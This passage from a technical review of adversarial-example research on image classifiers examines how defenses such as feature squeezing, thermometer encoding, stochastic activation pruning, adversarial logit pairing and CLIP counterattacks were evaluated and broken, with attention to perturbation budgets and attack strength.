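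That second fall probably overstates the defense's strength at 0.3. To change the black-and-white copy, an attack has to push pixels across the 0.5 cutoff, so it might raise a black pixel to 0.6. Clipping brings that pixel back to 0.3, where it rounds to black again. An attacker who knew the limit would instead change the gray edge pixels, which Schott and colleagues' tests suggest this rounding leaves exposed. The full detector is harder to fool, because the answers on all the copies must agree almost exactly. Still, the 1% is a minimum for what an attacker could achieve at 0.3, because nobody in this exchange ran an attack designed for that budget.

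Calling the attack "unbounded" is also misleading, because it minimizes distance. The successful untargeted examples had an average L2 distance of 2.80, lower than the average for any of the MNIST attacks in the defenders' own tests. This comparison somewhat favors the attacker, because untargeted attacks need less distortion than targeted ones and the 2.80 covers only the images on which the attack worked. The largest change to any single pixel averaged 0.79, well above 0.3.

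The reply covers only MNIST. Xu and colleagues did not test on CIFAR-10 because they had no version of the non-local means filter that the attack code could use. The CIFAR-10 examples from He and colleagues had an average score of 0.17, far below the threshold of 1.14 that Xu and colleagues later adopted, but they were made to attack a detector without that filter. *Adaptive and Diverse Techniques for Generating Adversarial Examples* (He, 2018), a doctoral dissertation completed after the NDSS talk, repeats the original results and again reports average L2 distances without a limit.

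The defenders also tried drawing the rounding cutoff at random around 0.5. With no limit on the perturbation, the untargeted attack's success rate fell from 68% to 17%, then recovered to 47% when the attacker optimized against three cutoffs at once. The average L2 distance of the successful examples rose from 2.80 to 3.63. Randomness made the attack harder but did not stop it. Here too, whether the larger distance matters depends on a limit that neither side had set beforehand.

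### Turning up epsilon and kappa

In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) took the simpler approach of computing adversarial examples on the undefended classifier, ignoring the detector, and then checking whether the detector caught them. They used the defenders' classifiers and thresholds, with 100 random test images per dataset. They raised κ from a starting value of 10 for the C&W attack and for EAD, their own attack with an added L1 penalty, and raised ε for the iterated gradient-sign attack from the defenders' values of 0.3 and 0.008.

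Raising κ helps an adversarial example evade the detector on MNIST because it gives the wrong class a larger lead in raw score, and so more room to lose some of that lead to squeezing. Suppose the classifier is almost certain of the wrong class on the original image, and on a squeezed copy that class leads the only other class with a non-negligible probability by m points. The second class then has a probability of 1/(1 + eᵐ) on the copy, so the detector's score is about 2/(1 + eᵐ). To stay under the MNIST threshold of 0.0029, m must be at least about 6.5. An example with an initial lead of 10 can lose only 3.5 points to squeezing before the detector catches it, whereas one with a lead of 30 can lose 23.5. On CIFAR-10, even a tie between the two classes gives a score of 1, which is under the threshold.

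The table gives the untargeted results. Sharma and Chen list average distances even where success is 0%, so the averages appear to include images that fooled the classifier but not the detector. For the gradient-sign attack, they report the lowest ε at which it reached its highest success rate.

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST L2 | MNIST L-infinity | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 L2 | CIFAR-10 L-infinity |
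|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, κ = 10 | 0% | 1.96 | 0.57 | 32% | 0.27 | 0.033 |
| C&W, κ = 30 | 64% | 3.02 | 0.75 | 78% | 0.71 | 0.073 |
| EAD, κ = 10 | 24% | 2.29 | 0.88 | 46% | 0.38 | 0.079 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 95% | 3.26 | 0.96 | 78% | 0.88 | 0.146 |
| Iterated gradient sign | 100% | 10.17 | 0.90 | 100% | 1.83 | 0.070 |

On CIFAR-10, the gradient-sign attack reached a 100% success rate at a perturbation budget of 0.070, or about 18/255, which is nine times the budget in the defenders' test and a little over twice the usual 8/255. Sharma and Chen do not report a success rate at 8/255, which would have been the most useful figure for comparing this defense with others.

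On MNIST, the same attack needed a budget of 0.9, three times the usual value, and Sharma and Chen concede that the resulting images have "clear distortion". They maintain that the EAD images, like the gradient-sign images on CIFAR-10, are only minimally distorted. Their strongest MNIST evidence is therefore the rise in EAD's success rate from 24% at κ = 10 to 95% at κ = 30. The detector's 98.2% detection rate evidently depended on the κ that the defenders had chosen.

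Sharma and Chen's attack is in one respect more damaging than He and colleagues' adaptive one, because it defeated the detector without adapting to it. Xu and colleagues' main detection rates assume this kind of attacker, who is unaware of the detector. The detector therefore failed a test less demanding than the adaptive attacks that, by 2020, Tramèr and colleagues described as the "de facto standard" for testing defenses.

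### Testing at the largest distortion that still looks right

Sharma and Chen concluded from these results that defenders should test against adversarial examples of "maximal distortion", as long as the images still look like the originals. A real attacker gains nothing by stopping at the smallest change that works, but a minimum-norm attack at a low κ does stop there, so a defense that erases small changes will look strong against it. Testing with larger changes would have exposed this weakness before publication.

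Nobody can say where the maximum lies. Xu et al. presented MNIST examples with an average L2 distance of 2.80 and an average largest change of 0.79 as typical of images that people would find suspicious or unrecognizable. Sharma and Chen saw minimal distortion in EAD examples with averages of 3.26 and 0.96. He et al. described a distance of 4.76 as "still very small". The images may look different because the attacks leave different patterns, but each team judged its own pictures and none asked outside observers. This standard cannot settle the dispute because it lets each side reach the verdict that suits it.

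Testing only at the maximum budget would also hide where a detector starts to fail. A detector that fails at 18/255 might still work at 8/255 or might already fail at 4/255, and a user would want to know which. Sharma and Chen ran the gradient-sign attack at a series of budgets, so they could have reported this for that attack, but they published only the end point.

Their demand is more useful as a rule about attack settings. A defender who reports results for C&W at κ = 10 could easily also run the attack at 20, 30 and 40 and print the distances beside the detection rates. Readers could then apply whatever distance limit they think reasonable.

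### Whether the defenders had claimed a budget

Xu and colleagues' threat model specifies what the attacker knows and wants, but not how much the attacker may change an image. The rule that a break must stay within the defender's threat model therefore cannot settle whether a stronger attack counts as a break. Taken literally, a claim of robustness to changes of any size is false, as the defenders implied when they objected to unlimited attacks.

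One could instead treat the settings of Xu and colleagues' tests as an implied claim. Their gradient-sign attacks on MNIST changed each pixel by at most 0.3, a limit that both He and colleagues' attack and EAD exceeded. But the headline detection figure of 98.2% also counts C&W L2 images, in which the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.66, and JSMA images, in which it was 1.0. Xu and colleagues could not consistently count those detections and dismiss another attack for exceeding 0.3. Measured by L2 distance, EAD at κ = 20 evaded the MNIST detector on 80% of images with an average distance of 2.77, which was lower than for any attack in Xu and colleagues' own MNIST tests.

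They treated 0.3 as a limit on the attacker only when replying to He and colleagues, on the grounds that many papers considered it reasonable. It is a fair choice for MNIST, but they made it after seeing the attack and gave no limit for CIFAR-10. They also sometimes went above 0.3 when comparing defenses. At a budget of 0.4, they reported 87.6% accuracy for a network with one-bit rounding and 14.8% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which had claimed robustness only up to 0.3. The attack in that comparison did not take the rounding into account.

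The default settings of a minimum-norm attack imply even less about a perturbation budget, because the distances the attack produces are results of the test and would have been smaller for a more fragile classifier. A defender who reports only such a test has claimed a detection rate against one program with one set of options. When Sharma and Chen changed an option, the rate fell sharply, which shows that it does not generalize but does not make the original figure wrong.

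In the strict sense, neither attack is a break. The result closest to one is the C&W attack on CIFAR-10 at κ = 10, which Sharma and Chen hardly discuss. It uses the defenders' confidence setting, and its average L2 distance of 0.27 is slightly below the 0.29 in the defenders' test. The only difference is that the attacker accepts any wrong class, which the defenders' threat model allows. The detector had caught every targeted example of this kind, but it missed the untargeted ones on 32 of 100 images.

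## Breaks kept within the claimed budget: the ICLR 2018 defenses and Adversarial Logit Pairing

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner avoided disputes over perturbation budgets by attacking each defense at a budget its own developers had used. Attacks that exceed a threat model are often easy, but one that succeeds within it shows that the original evaluation was inadequate and the security claim was wrong, as they explain in the final version of their 2018 paper.

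They applied this rule to nine papers at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Six defenses failed completely and one failed partially. The other two held up. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Cascade adversarial training had claimed much lower accuracy, at half that budget.

Athalye and colleagues saw some value in larger budgets. The slides for their conference talk list accuracy under existing threat models and accuracy under more permissive ones as separate measures of progress. In the paper, they ask anyone who tests a defense under a different threat model to say so.

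Some attacks used a smaller budget than the defense claimed, which makes the result stronger. Every perturbation allowed at 0.015 is also allowed at 0.031, so an attack that leaves 1% accuracy at the smaller budget proves that accuracy at the larger one is at most 1%. The defender also cannot concede 0.031 and claim robustness at 0.02 instead.

In all seven defenses, the gradient that PGD and similar attacks follow was missing, random or useless. Athalye and colleagues called this weakness "obfuscated gradients" and got around it with two main techniques. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the image through the real defense but computes the gradient using a smooth function with similar output in its place. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many runs of a randomized defense. Both improve the attack's search without enlarging the perturbation.

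One of the seven was a detector that measures how far an image lies from its neighbors. Athalye and colleagues evaded it with high-confidence adversarial examples computed on the undefended classifier, much as Sharma and Chen had evaded feature squeezing. But Athalye's group cut accuracy to 5% while keeping every change within 0.031, so their attack could not be faulted for exceeding the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

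### Thermometer encoding

In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues replaced each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so an attacker gets no useful gradient. The defenders therefore built LS-PGA, an attack designed for these stepped inputs. Against it, the encoding without adversarial training kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

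Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, replacing the defense's steps with a continuous ramp when they computed gradients. Accuracy fell to 1% at a perturbation of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. They found that the defended network did no better than an ordinary one.

Buckman and colleagues got their best reported result by combining the encoding with adversarial training, which gave 79.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with a previous best of 50.00%. Athalye and colleagues reproduced this defense at 80% accuracy against LS-PGA with a budget of 0.031, then reduced its accuracy to 30% with their own attack. Adversarial training without the encoding reaches 47%. Athalye and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to training against LS-PGA, a comparatively weak attack.

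In the defenders' own tests, adversarial examples computed on a different network, one with ordinary adversarial training, lowered the accuracy of the combined defense to 67%. LS-PGA, which had full access to the defended network, lowered it only to 80%. An attacker with more access should never do worse, so LS-PGA was evidently missing adversarial examples within the budget.

In a February 2018 version of their paper, Athalye and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the budget for networks with and without the encoding, so readers could compare them at whichever budget they cared about. They concluded from the plot that the encoding has limited value by itself and makes adversarial training worse.

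### Stochastic activation pruning and a faulty re-implementation

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, made the network itself random. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) switches off some of the neurons in each layer every time the network runs, and scales up the rest to compensate. It draws neurons at random r times, with replacement, favoring those with larger outputs. If neuron j accounts for a share pⱼ of the layer's total output, its chance of surviving is

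$$q_j = 1-(1-p_j)^{r}$$

The defenders recommended setting r to the number of neurons in the layer. In a wide layer, a neuron of average output is then kept about 63% of the time.

They published results for budgets from 1 to 64 brightness levels. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracies they report under an iterated gradient-sign attack.

| Budget (brightness levels) | Undefended network | SAP, attack computed on SAP | SAP, attack computed on the undefended network |
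|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

The last two columns show the same warning sign as the thermometer results. At a budget of 4, examples computed on the undefended network did far more damage than examples computed on SAP itself. Dhillon and colleagues noticed this and explained that gradients from the randomized network are noisy and take a lot of computation. The attack also took only four steps at that budget, because it moved one brightness level at a time, and it left even the undefended network with 31.0% accuracy.

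Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random runs at each step and reported 9% accuracy at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. These budgets are about 4 and 8 brightness levels, well within the range the defenders had plotted.

Both figures were wrong for the defense as published. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explain in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that Carlini's re-implementation of SAP left out a step. The original averages the network's outputs over many random runs, which restores some of the accuracy lost to pruning. Without the averaging, Carlini had to double r to get accuracy on unaltered images back to about 83%. By the formula above, an average neuron is then kept about 86% of the time, so his version pruned far less than the original.

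The 2018 attack failed on the correct version. Even after more than 10,000 steps, it produced the chosen wrong class on fewer than half of the images at a perturbation budget of 0.031, while examples computed on the undefended network did so on 70%. Dhillon and Carlini therefore tried BPDA, running each image through the pruned network but computing the gradient as if no pruning took place. This reduced accuracy to 0.1% at the same budget.

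The break at 0.031 therefore stands, although the original attack did not work. The erratum gives no accuracy at 0.015, so the original result at that budget has no replacement. At about that budget, the lowest accuracy any of these papers reports for the correct version is 50.8%, from the defenders' own transferred examples. The repaired attack would probably reduce accuracy much further, but the 9% figure should no longer count as evidence.

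Athalye and colleagues matched the claimed budget but still faced a different objection, that they had attacked the wrong defense. According to their talk slides, they reproduced the original claims first and showed the defenders their results, but neither check caught the mistake. Dhillon and Carlini say it was discovered because both teams had released their code. They add that needing a different setting of r should have raised suspicion at the time.

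### Input transformations and three figures for one budget

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried to remove perturbations from ImageNet photographs before classifying them. They tested cropping and rescaling, reduced color depth, and JPEG compression, but thought two less common methods were the most promising. Total variance minimization keeps a random set of pixels and reconstructs the simplest image consistent with them. Image quilting rebuilds the image from small patches of unaltered photographs.

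Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over the defense's random choices. For transformations without a usable gradient, they computed the gradient as if the transformation had left the image unchanged. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0%, with every image classified as the wrong class they had chosen, at what they describe as the smallest perturbation budget in Guo and colleagues' paper.

They give that budget in three ways that do not agree. Their results table lists an L2 distance of 0.005. In the text, they describe a root-mean-square perturbation of 0.05 and equate it with a "normalized" distance of 0.01, as Guo and colleagues define it. Both the February and final versions contain the discrepancy.

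The definitions are enough to resolve it. For an image x with n brightness values between 0 and 1 and a perturbation δ, the two measures are

$$\text{RMS}(\delta)=\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{n}},\qquad \text{normalized}(\delta)=\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\|x\|_2}=\frac{\text{RMS}(\delta)}{\text{RMS}(x)}$$

The 0.05 in the text is almost certainly a misprint for the 0.005 in the table. No brightness value exceeds 1, so RMS(x) can't exceed 1 either. A normalized distance of 0.01 therefore means a root-mean-square change of at most 0.01, which rules out 0.05. The table's 0.005 implies a root-mean-square brightness of 0.5, which is typical of a photograph.

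Multiplying these root-mean-square figures by √n gives the ordinary L2 length. The classifier that Athalye and colleagues attacked takes color images of 299 × 299 pixels, so n is 268,203 and √n is about 518.

| Figure in the paper | Total L2 length | Root-mean-square change in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 root-mean-square | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.05 root-mean-square | 25.9 | 12.8 |
| 0.01 normalized, image brightness 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
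| 0.01 normalized, all-white image (the maximum) | 5.2 | 2.6 |

For comparison, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 16.2, so the attack used roughly a sixth of the length that this common L-infinity budget allows.

The paper's description of its L2 distances as normalized by the total number of pixels is also ambiguous. Taken literally, it means dividing the length by n instead of √n. A distance of 0.005 would then correspond to a total length of 1,341, but even turning an all-black image white gives only 518, so the figure must be a root-mean-square value.

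The misplaced zero determines whether the attack appears to stay within budget. Guo and colleagues tested attacks up to a normalized distance of about 0.08. On a photograph of brightness 0.5, a root-mean-square change of 0.05 is a normalized distance of 0.1, which would exceed that budget. The actual change of 0.005 is a distance of 0.01, well within it. Guo and colleagues' tables use a distance of 0.06, six times the attackers' figure. At that distance, networks trained with cropping, total variance minimization or quilting kept between 30.5% and 49.5% accuracy.

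Athalye and colleagues stayed within the perturbation budget, but their claim to have kept to the whole threat model is weaker. Guo and colleagues tested against attackers who had the network but did not know about the transformation, and against attackers who had neither the network nor that knowledge. Athalye and colleagues gave their attacker both. After corresponding with the defenders, they note that quilting may be stronger if the attacker lacks full information about the process.

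Still, Guo and colleagues set out to find defenses that remain effective when the attacker has information about the defense strategy, and they argued that randomness makes their methods hard to attack even for someone who knows them. The attack disproves that argument, but it does not contradict the accuracies they measured against less informed attackers.

### Adversarial Logit Pairing

By early 2018, adversarial training was the one defense with a substantial claim that Athalye and colleagues had failed to reduce, but nobody had made it work on ImageNet. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, set out to do so and to improve on it. Adversarial Logit Pairing (ALP) penalizes the network when its logits, or raw class scores, for an image differ from those for the perturbed version. For a batch of m images xᵢ with perturbed versions x̃ᵢ, training minimizes

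$$J+\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D\big(f(x_i),f(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

where J is the usual adversarial training loss, f gives the logits, D measures how far apart they are and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Adversarial Logit Pairing claimed that the ALP network classified 27.9% of ImageNet images correctly under targeted white-box attacks with budgets up to 16/255. Adversarial training without the pairing reached 3.9%, and the best earlier defense reached 1.5%.

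Kannan and colleagues used attacks of at most 10 steps, each changing a pixel by at most 2/255. A pixel that starts at its original value needs eight such steps to reach the edge of a 16/255 budget, which leaves few steps to search for a better combination of changes within that budget.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested a network that the defenders had released. They kept the budget at 16/255 and the attack targeted, but ran PGD for more steps. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 in the defenders' own evaluation code significantly lowered accuracy. With up to 1,000 steps, the attack produced the chosen wrong class on 98.6% of images, and the network classified 0.6% correctly.

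They also plotted the loss around individual images. Adversarial examples still existed for the ALP network, but the attack needed more steps to find them because the network's loss surface was sometimes bumpier and lower near the original image than an ordinary network's.

Kannan and colleagues had also made their task easier by claiming robustness only to targeted attacks. A network that resists being pushed toward one randomly chosen class may still be easy to push into one of the other 998 wrong classes. They justified the choice by citing Athalye and colleagues' advice that targeted attacks are more meaningful on ImageNet, where confusing two dog breeds matters little. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this advice was for attackers, and that defenders should be tested against untargeted attacks, which are easier to carry out. Under those attacks, the released network's accuracy was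 0.1%. The final version of Athalye and colleagues' paper makes the same distinction explicitly, which the February version did not.

### The reply about unreleased models

The defenders acknowledged the result in private correspondence but said the numbers in their paper came from different models, which they had not released and were still investigating.

Nobody outside the team could check this. The ImageNet training had taken about six days on 53 GPUs, so few critics could train a replacement. The published details give the reply some support. The 27.9% figure is for an InceptionV3 network, while Engstrom and colleagues attacked a residual network that had also been trained differently. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) point out in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that the released network was trained to classify only clean images, with perturbed ones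 used just for the pairing penalty. Kannan and colleagues had mainly recommended training on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images.

The attack therefore breaks the released network but does not directly disprove the 27.9% figure. It still casts doubt on that figure, because the defenders measured it with fewer than 20 steps, and 20 proved too few on the released network. A defender who wants to rely on unreleased models should at least run the longer attack on them and publish the result.

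Engstrom and colleagues plotted the success rates of targeted and untargeted attacks for every budget from 0 to 16/255, rather than only the one in dispute. They included an undefended network on the same axes for comparison. At 16/255, both networks had roughly 0% accuracy, so ALP did not have the large advantage claimed for it at that budget.

Any benefit from ALP at smaller budgets appears on the plot as a gap between the two networks' lines. The end point can't show this benefit, because two networks that both score zero there may have lost accuracy at very different rates. The comparison with the undefended network matters most at the smallest budgets, where even an ordinary classifier keeps some accuracy.

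### A smaller gain

Mosbach and colleagues tested the recommended version of ALP by training their own networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They held the budget fixed, varied the attack's step size and number of steps, and restarted it from many random points. A released ALP network for Tiny ImageNet had 31.8% accuracy under a 10-step attack with a budget of 16/255. With 400 larger steps, its accuracy fell to 10.0%, and with 100 restarts to 3.6%.

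Two methods from Kannan and colleagues' paper that need less computation did worse. One of them, logit squeezing, keeps the logits small. On MNIST at the usual budget of 0.3, its accuracy fell from 70.6% under the default PGD settings to 5.0% under the strongest attack. Mosbach and colleagues had to train this network themselves, and its starting accuracy was below the 86.4% that Kannan and colleagues had reported, so it may not match the original exactly.

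ALP combined with adversarial training was more robust. The table gives accuracy under the strongest PGD attack for networks trained with and without ALP, either on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images or only on perturbed ones. Budgets are in brightness levels. Only the Tiny ImageNet attacks are targeted.

| Images and budget | Mixed training | Mixed training + ALP | Perturbed images only | Perturbed images only + ALP |
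|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 76.5 | 88.2% | 89.9% | 88.0% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 16 | 7.3% | 10.5% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 16 | 9.4% | 13.5% | 16.3% | 16.5% |

With mixed training, ALP adds 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points, whereas Kannan and colleagues had reported a gain of 24 points on ImageNet. When models train only on perturbed images, the benefit disappears or becomes a loss. The 0.2-point gain on Tiny ImageNet amounts to two images, since Mosbach and colleagues tested 1,000.

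Even the gains measured with mixed training may be overstated, because ALP distorts the loss surface in these networks too. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether ALP had made the networks more robust or only harder to attack. On Tiny ImageNet, training without clean images raised robust accuracy from 9.4% to 16.3%, considerably more than adding ALP did, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 46.3% to 41.2%.

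## Defenses whose reported robustness held only at small budgets

Attacking a defense at its stated budget tests whether the claim is true, but not whether the budget was large enough to matter. Budgets for color images usually range from 4/255 to 16/255, but some defenders have reported their main results at 1/255 or 2/255. An early example was Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test of feature squeezing at 0.008 (about 2/255).

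Ordinary image processing can erase a weak perturbation. JPEG compression cuts an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, writes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a set step. The steps are generally wider for fine patterns, which are faint in most photographs and round to zero. Suppose the step for one fine pattern is 20, and a perturbation with a budget of 1/255 gives that pattern a strength of 3, which rounds to zero. Scaled up to 5/255, the same perturbation gives it a strength of 15, which rounds to 20 and survives. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) concludes that the loss of fine detail is the main reason both formats recover accuracy. Rounding pixel brightness has a similar effect on MNIST digits.

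An undefended network also withstands some weak perturbations. Dhillon and colleagues' undefended network kept 66.3% accuracy under perturbations of one brightness level, so a defense with that score in the same test would have added no robustness.

A fair test therefore compares the defended network with an undefended one and an adversarially trained one at the defender's budget. The tester should then repeat all three measurements at the customary budget to see whether any advantage lasts.

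### JPEG compression

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, ran part of this test themselves. They attacked an ImageNet classifier with the one-step gradient sign method at three budgets, saved each altered image as a JPEG at quality 75, and classified it again. The classifier's accuracy on unaltered images was 58%. The last column below gives the share of the lost accuracy that compression restored.

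| Budget | Accuracy after attack | After attack and JPEG | Loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

Dziugaite and colleagues found that JPEG compression undid most of the damage at ε = 1/255 but less than a third at 5/255, near the low end of the customary ImageNet range. They called JPEG "far from a solution" because even their largest perturbations were barely visible. In the abstract they mention only perturbations of "small magnitude", but they give ε for every row of their results table.

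They also tested whether random noise of the same size would work as well. They took the changes that compression had made to each attacked image, shuffled them among the pixels and added them back. Accuracy at 1/255 fell to 7%, lower than with the attack alone, so JPEG evidently helps because of what it removes.

The scale of these budgets is slightly uncertain because the paper describes standardizing images to unit variance before adding ε/255. On that scale, 1/255 would be only about a quarter of a brightness level in a typical photograph. But the paper describes the noise in its example images as apparent at 5 and 10, which suggests that the budgets are in ordinary brightness levels.

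The 48% is also only an upper bound, because the attack took a single step and ignored the compression. Athalye and colleagues attacked Guo and colleagues' transformations, which included JPEG, and showed that compression fails even at small budgets against an attacker who expects it.

### Cascade adversarial training

Cascade adversarial training is one of the two ICLR 2018 defenses that survived Athalye and colleagues' attacks. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) proposed it in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* because one-step adversarial training protects poorly against iterated attacks. They train one network adversarially and run an iterated attack on it, at budgets from 1 to 16 brightness levels. They then train a second network on the resulting images and on one-step examples computed on the second network itself. A penalty called the pivot loss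 pulls the network's internal representation of a perturbed image toward that of the original.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies, with perturbation budgets in brightness levels. The middle column shows results for the pivot loss combined with ensemble adversarial training, which trains on one-step adversarial examples generated from several other networks.

| Attack and budget | One-step adversarial training | Ensemble + pivot loss | Cascade + pivot loss |
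|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, 2 | 86.0% | 77.6% | 82.4% |
| One-step, 16 | 95.2% | 54.5% | 69.1% |
| Iterated, 2 | 59.4% | 66.8% | 73.5% |
| Iterated, 4 | 9.2% | 38.3% | 42.5% |
| C&W, 2 | 25% | 38% | 27% |
| C&W, 4 | 4% | 16% | 15% |

The figures at 16 come only from one-step attacks, so they are weak evidence of robustness at that budget. One network scored 95.2% under attack, higher than its 92.3% on unaltered images. The strongest possible attack could not raise accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. Na and colleagues explain that a long step along the gradient can overshoot and make the image easier to classify.

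The C&W rows are the most informative. Na and colleagues ran this minimum-norm attack on 100 images and counted an image as correct if the smallest successful change exceeded the budget. At a budget of 4 levels, or about 0.015, the network trained with cascade training and the pivot loss got 15 images correct. Athalye and colleagues quote 16%, which matches the result for the network trained with the ensemble method, but a difference of one image in 100 is not meaningful.

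Athalye and colleagues could not lower this figure, and acknowledged that the defenders had already run a strong attack. They also pointed out that the claim was weak, since adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues' method keeps over 70% accuracy at the same budget. Cascade training has higher accuracy on unaltered images, at 91.5% compared with 87.3% for Mądry and colleagues' network, but this gain is small next to the loss of more than 50 points of robust accuracy.

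The same result limits the cascade network to about 15% at the customary budget of 8, where Mądry and colleagues' network kept 45.8%.

Na and colleagues used the customary budget of 0.3 on MNIST, where a network trained with the pivot loss classified 82 of 100 images correctly under the C&W attack and an undefended network classified none correctly. On CIFAR-10, they stopped the white-box iterated attacks at a budget of 4 without giving a reason, but little accuracy remained by that point. They state a budget for every attack in their tables but give none in the abstract.

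### Ensemble diversity training

The cascade result was weak but correct. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reported much higher accuracy at small budgets, but that accuracy did not hold under a better attack, even at those budgets.

Their defense averages the predictions of several networks and trains them to disagree about the wrong answers, so that a perturbation that fools one is less likely to fool the rest. For each network, they take the probabilities it gives to the wrong classes and scale this list to length 1. With these lists as the columns of a matrix M, the diversity is

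$$\text{diversity}=\det(M^\top M)$$

It equals 1 when the lists have no overlap and 0 when two of them are identical. Training rewards a high logarithm of this value and a spread-out average prediction. With ten classes and three networks, each network would ideally divide its leftover probability among a different three of the nine wrong classes.

Pang and colleagues tested PGD on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 0.01 and 0.02, or about 2.6 and 5.1 brightness levels.

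| Budget | Ordinary ensemble | Diversity training | Adversarially trained ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23.4% | 48.4% | Not reported |
| 0.02 | 6.6% | 30.4% | 32.8% |

The ordinary ensemble, which had no defense, scored 23.4% in the same test, nearly half of the 48.4%. At a budget of 0.02, diversity training did slightly worse than adversarial training, and the adversarially trained ensemble was a weak baseline. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for Mądry and colleagues' network at a larger budget, 0.031, and under a stronger attack, although that network is also much bigger.

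The budgets on the other datasets were also small. PGD attacks used 0.1 and 0.15 on MNIST, at most half the customary 0.3, and 0.005 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. At 0.005 on CIFAR-100, diversity training scored 32.1% and the ordinary ensemble 26.6%. The paper gives all of these budgets in its tables but none in its abstract.

The attack was also too short. It took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so no pixel could move more than ε in total. A pixel that started at random on the wrong side of its original value therefore couldn't reach the opposite edge of the allowed range. This probably explains why, as Tramèr and colleagues noticed, the same attack often did more damage when it started from the unaltered image, though a random start should normally weaken an attack only slightly.

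Tramèr and colleagues attacked the released networks with the budget kept at 0.01. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using more steps lowered it to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, and making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. They then used an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves toward the original along the boundary between right and wrong answers. This lowered accuracy to 5%, and to 0% after a few repeats, which also disproves the claim at the larger budget of 0.02.

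One of their reasons for suspicion was weaker than it looked, because it compared results from two different attacks. They found it unlikely that diversity training would beat adversarial training by 30.4% to 27.8% at a budget of 0.02. But the 30.4% was measured under PGD, and the 27.8% under the version that starts from the unaltered image. When both defenses were tested with PGD, adversarial training did better.

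Testing at a small budget and using a weak attack are separate faults, so a customary budget would not have prevented this failure. Another ensemble defense, based on error-correcting codes, had reported 57% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to under 5% at the same budget.

### Test-time defenses for CLIP

Small budgets have returned in work on defending CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP classifies an image by choosing the closest match from a set of phrases such as "a photo of a dog", so it can handle datasets it was never trained to label. Retraining it to resist attacks takes a lot of computation and lowers its accuracy on ordinary images, so several groups have proposed test-time defenses, which leave the model unchanged and process each image as it arrives.

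Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, noticed that slight random noise moves CLIP's embedding of an adversarial image, its internal representation of that image, unusually little. Their defense adds noise to each image and measures how far the embedding moves. If it moves very little, the defense runs a "counterattack", which searches for a change to the image of up to 4/255 that pushes the embedding as far as possible from where it was.

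The main results use a budget of 1/255, and a second set uses 4/255. The table gives averages over 16 datasets under a 10-step PGD attack.

| Defense | Unaltered images | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Random noise of up to 4/255 | 61.6% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| Averaging over cropped and flipped copies | 61.8% | 33.3% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning at 1/255 (TeCoA) | 40.3% | 26.5% | 6.5% |
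| Adversarial fine-tuning at 4/255 (TeCoA) | 35.6% | Not reported | 10.0% |
| Counterattack | 59.8% or 56.0% | 39.2% | 20.6% |

An undefended CLIP classifies almost no attacked images correctly, even at a perturbation budget of 1/255, so little of the 39.2% would remain without the defense. Random noise four times the size of the attacker's budget barely helped, which is consistent with the JPEG experiment.

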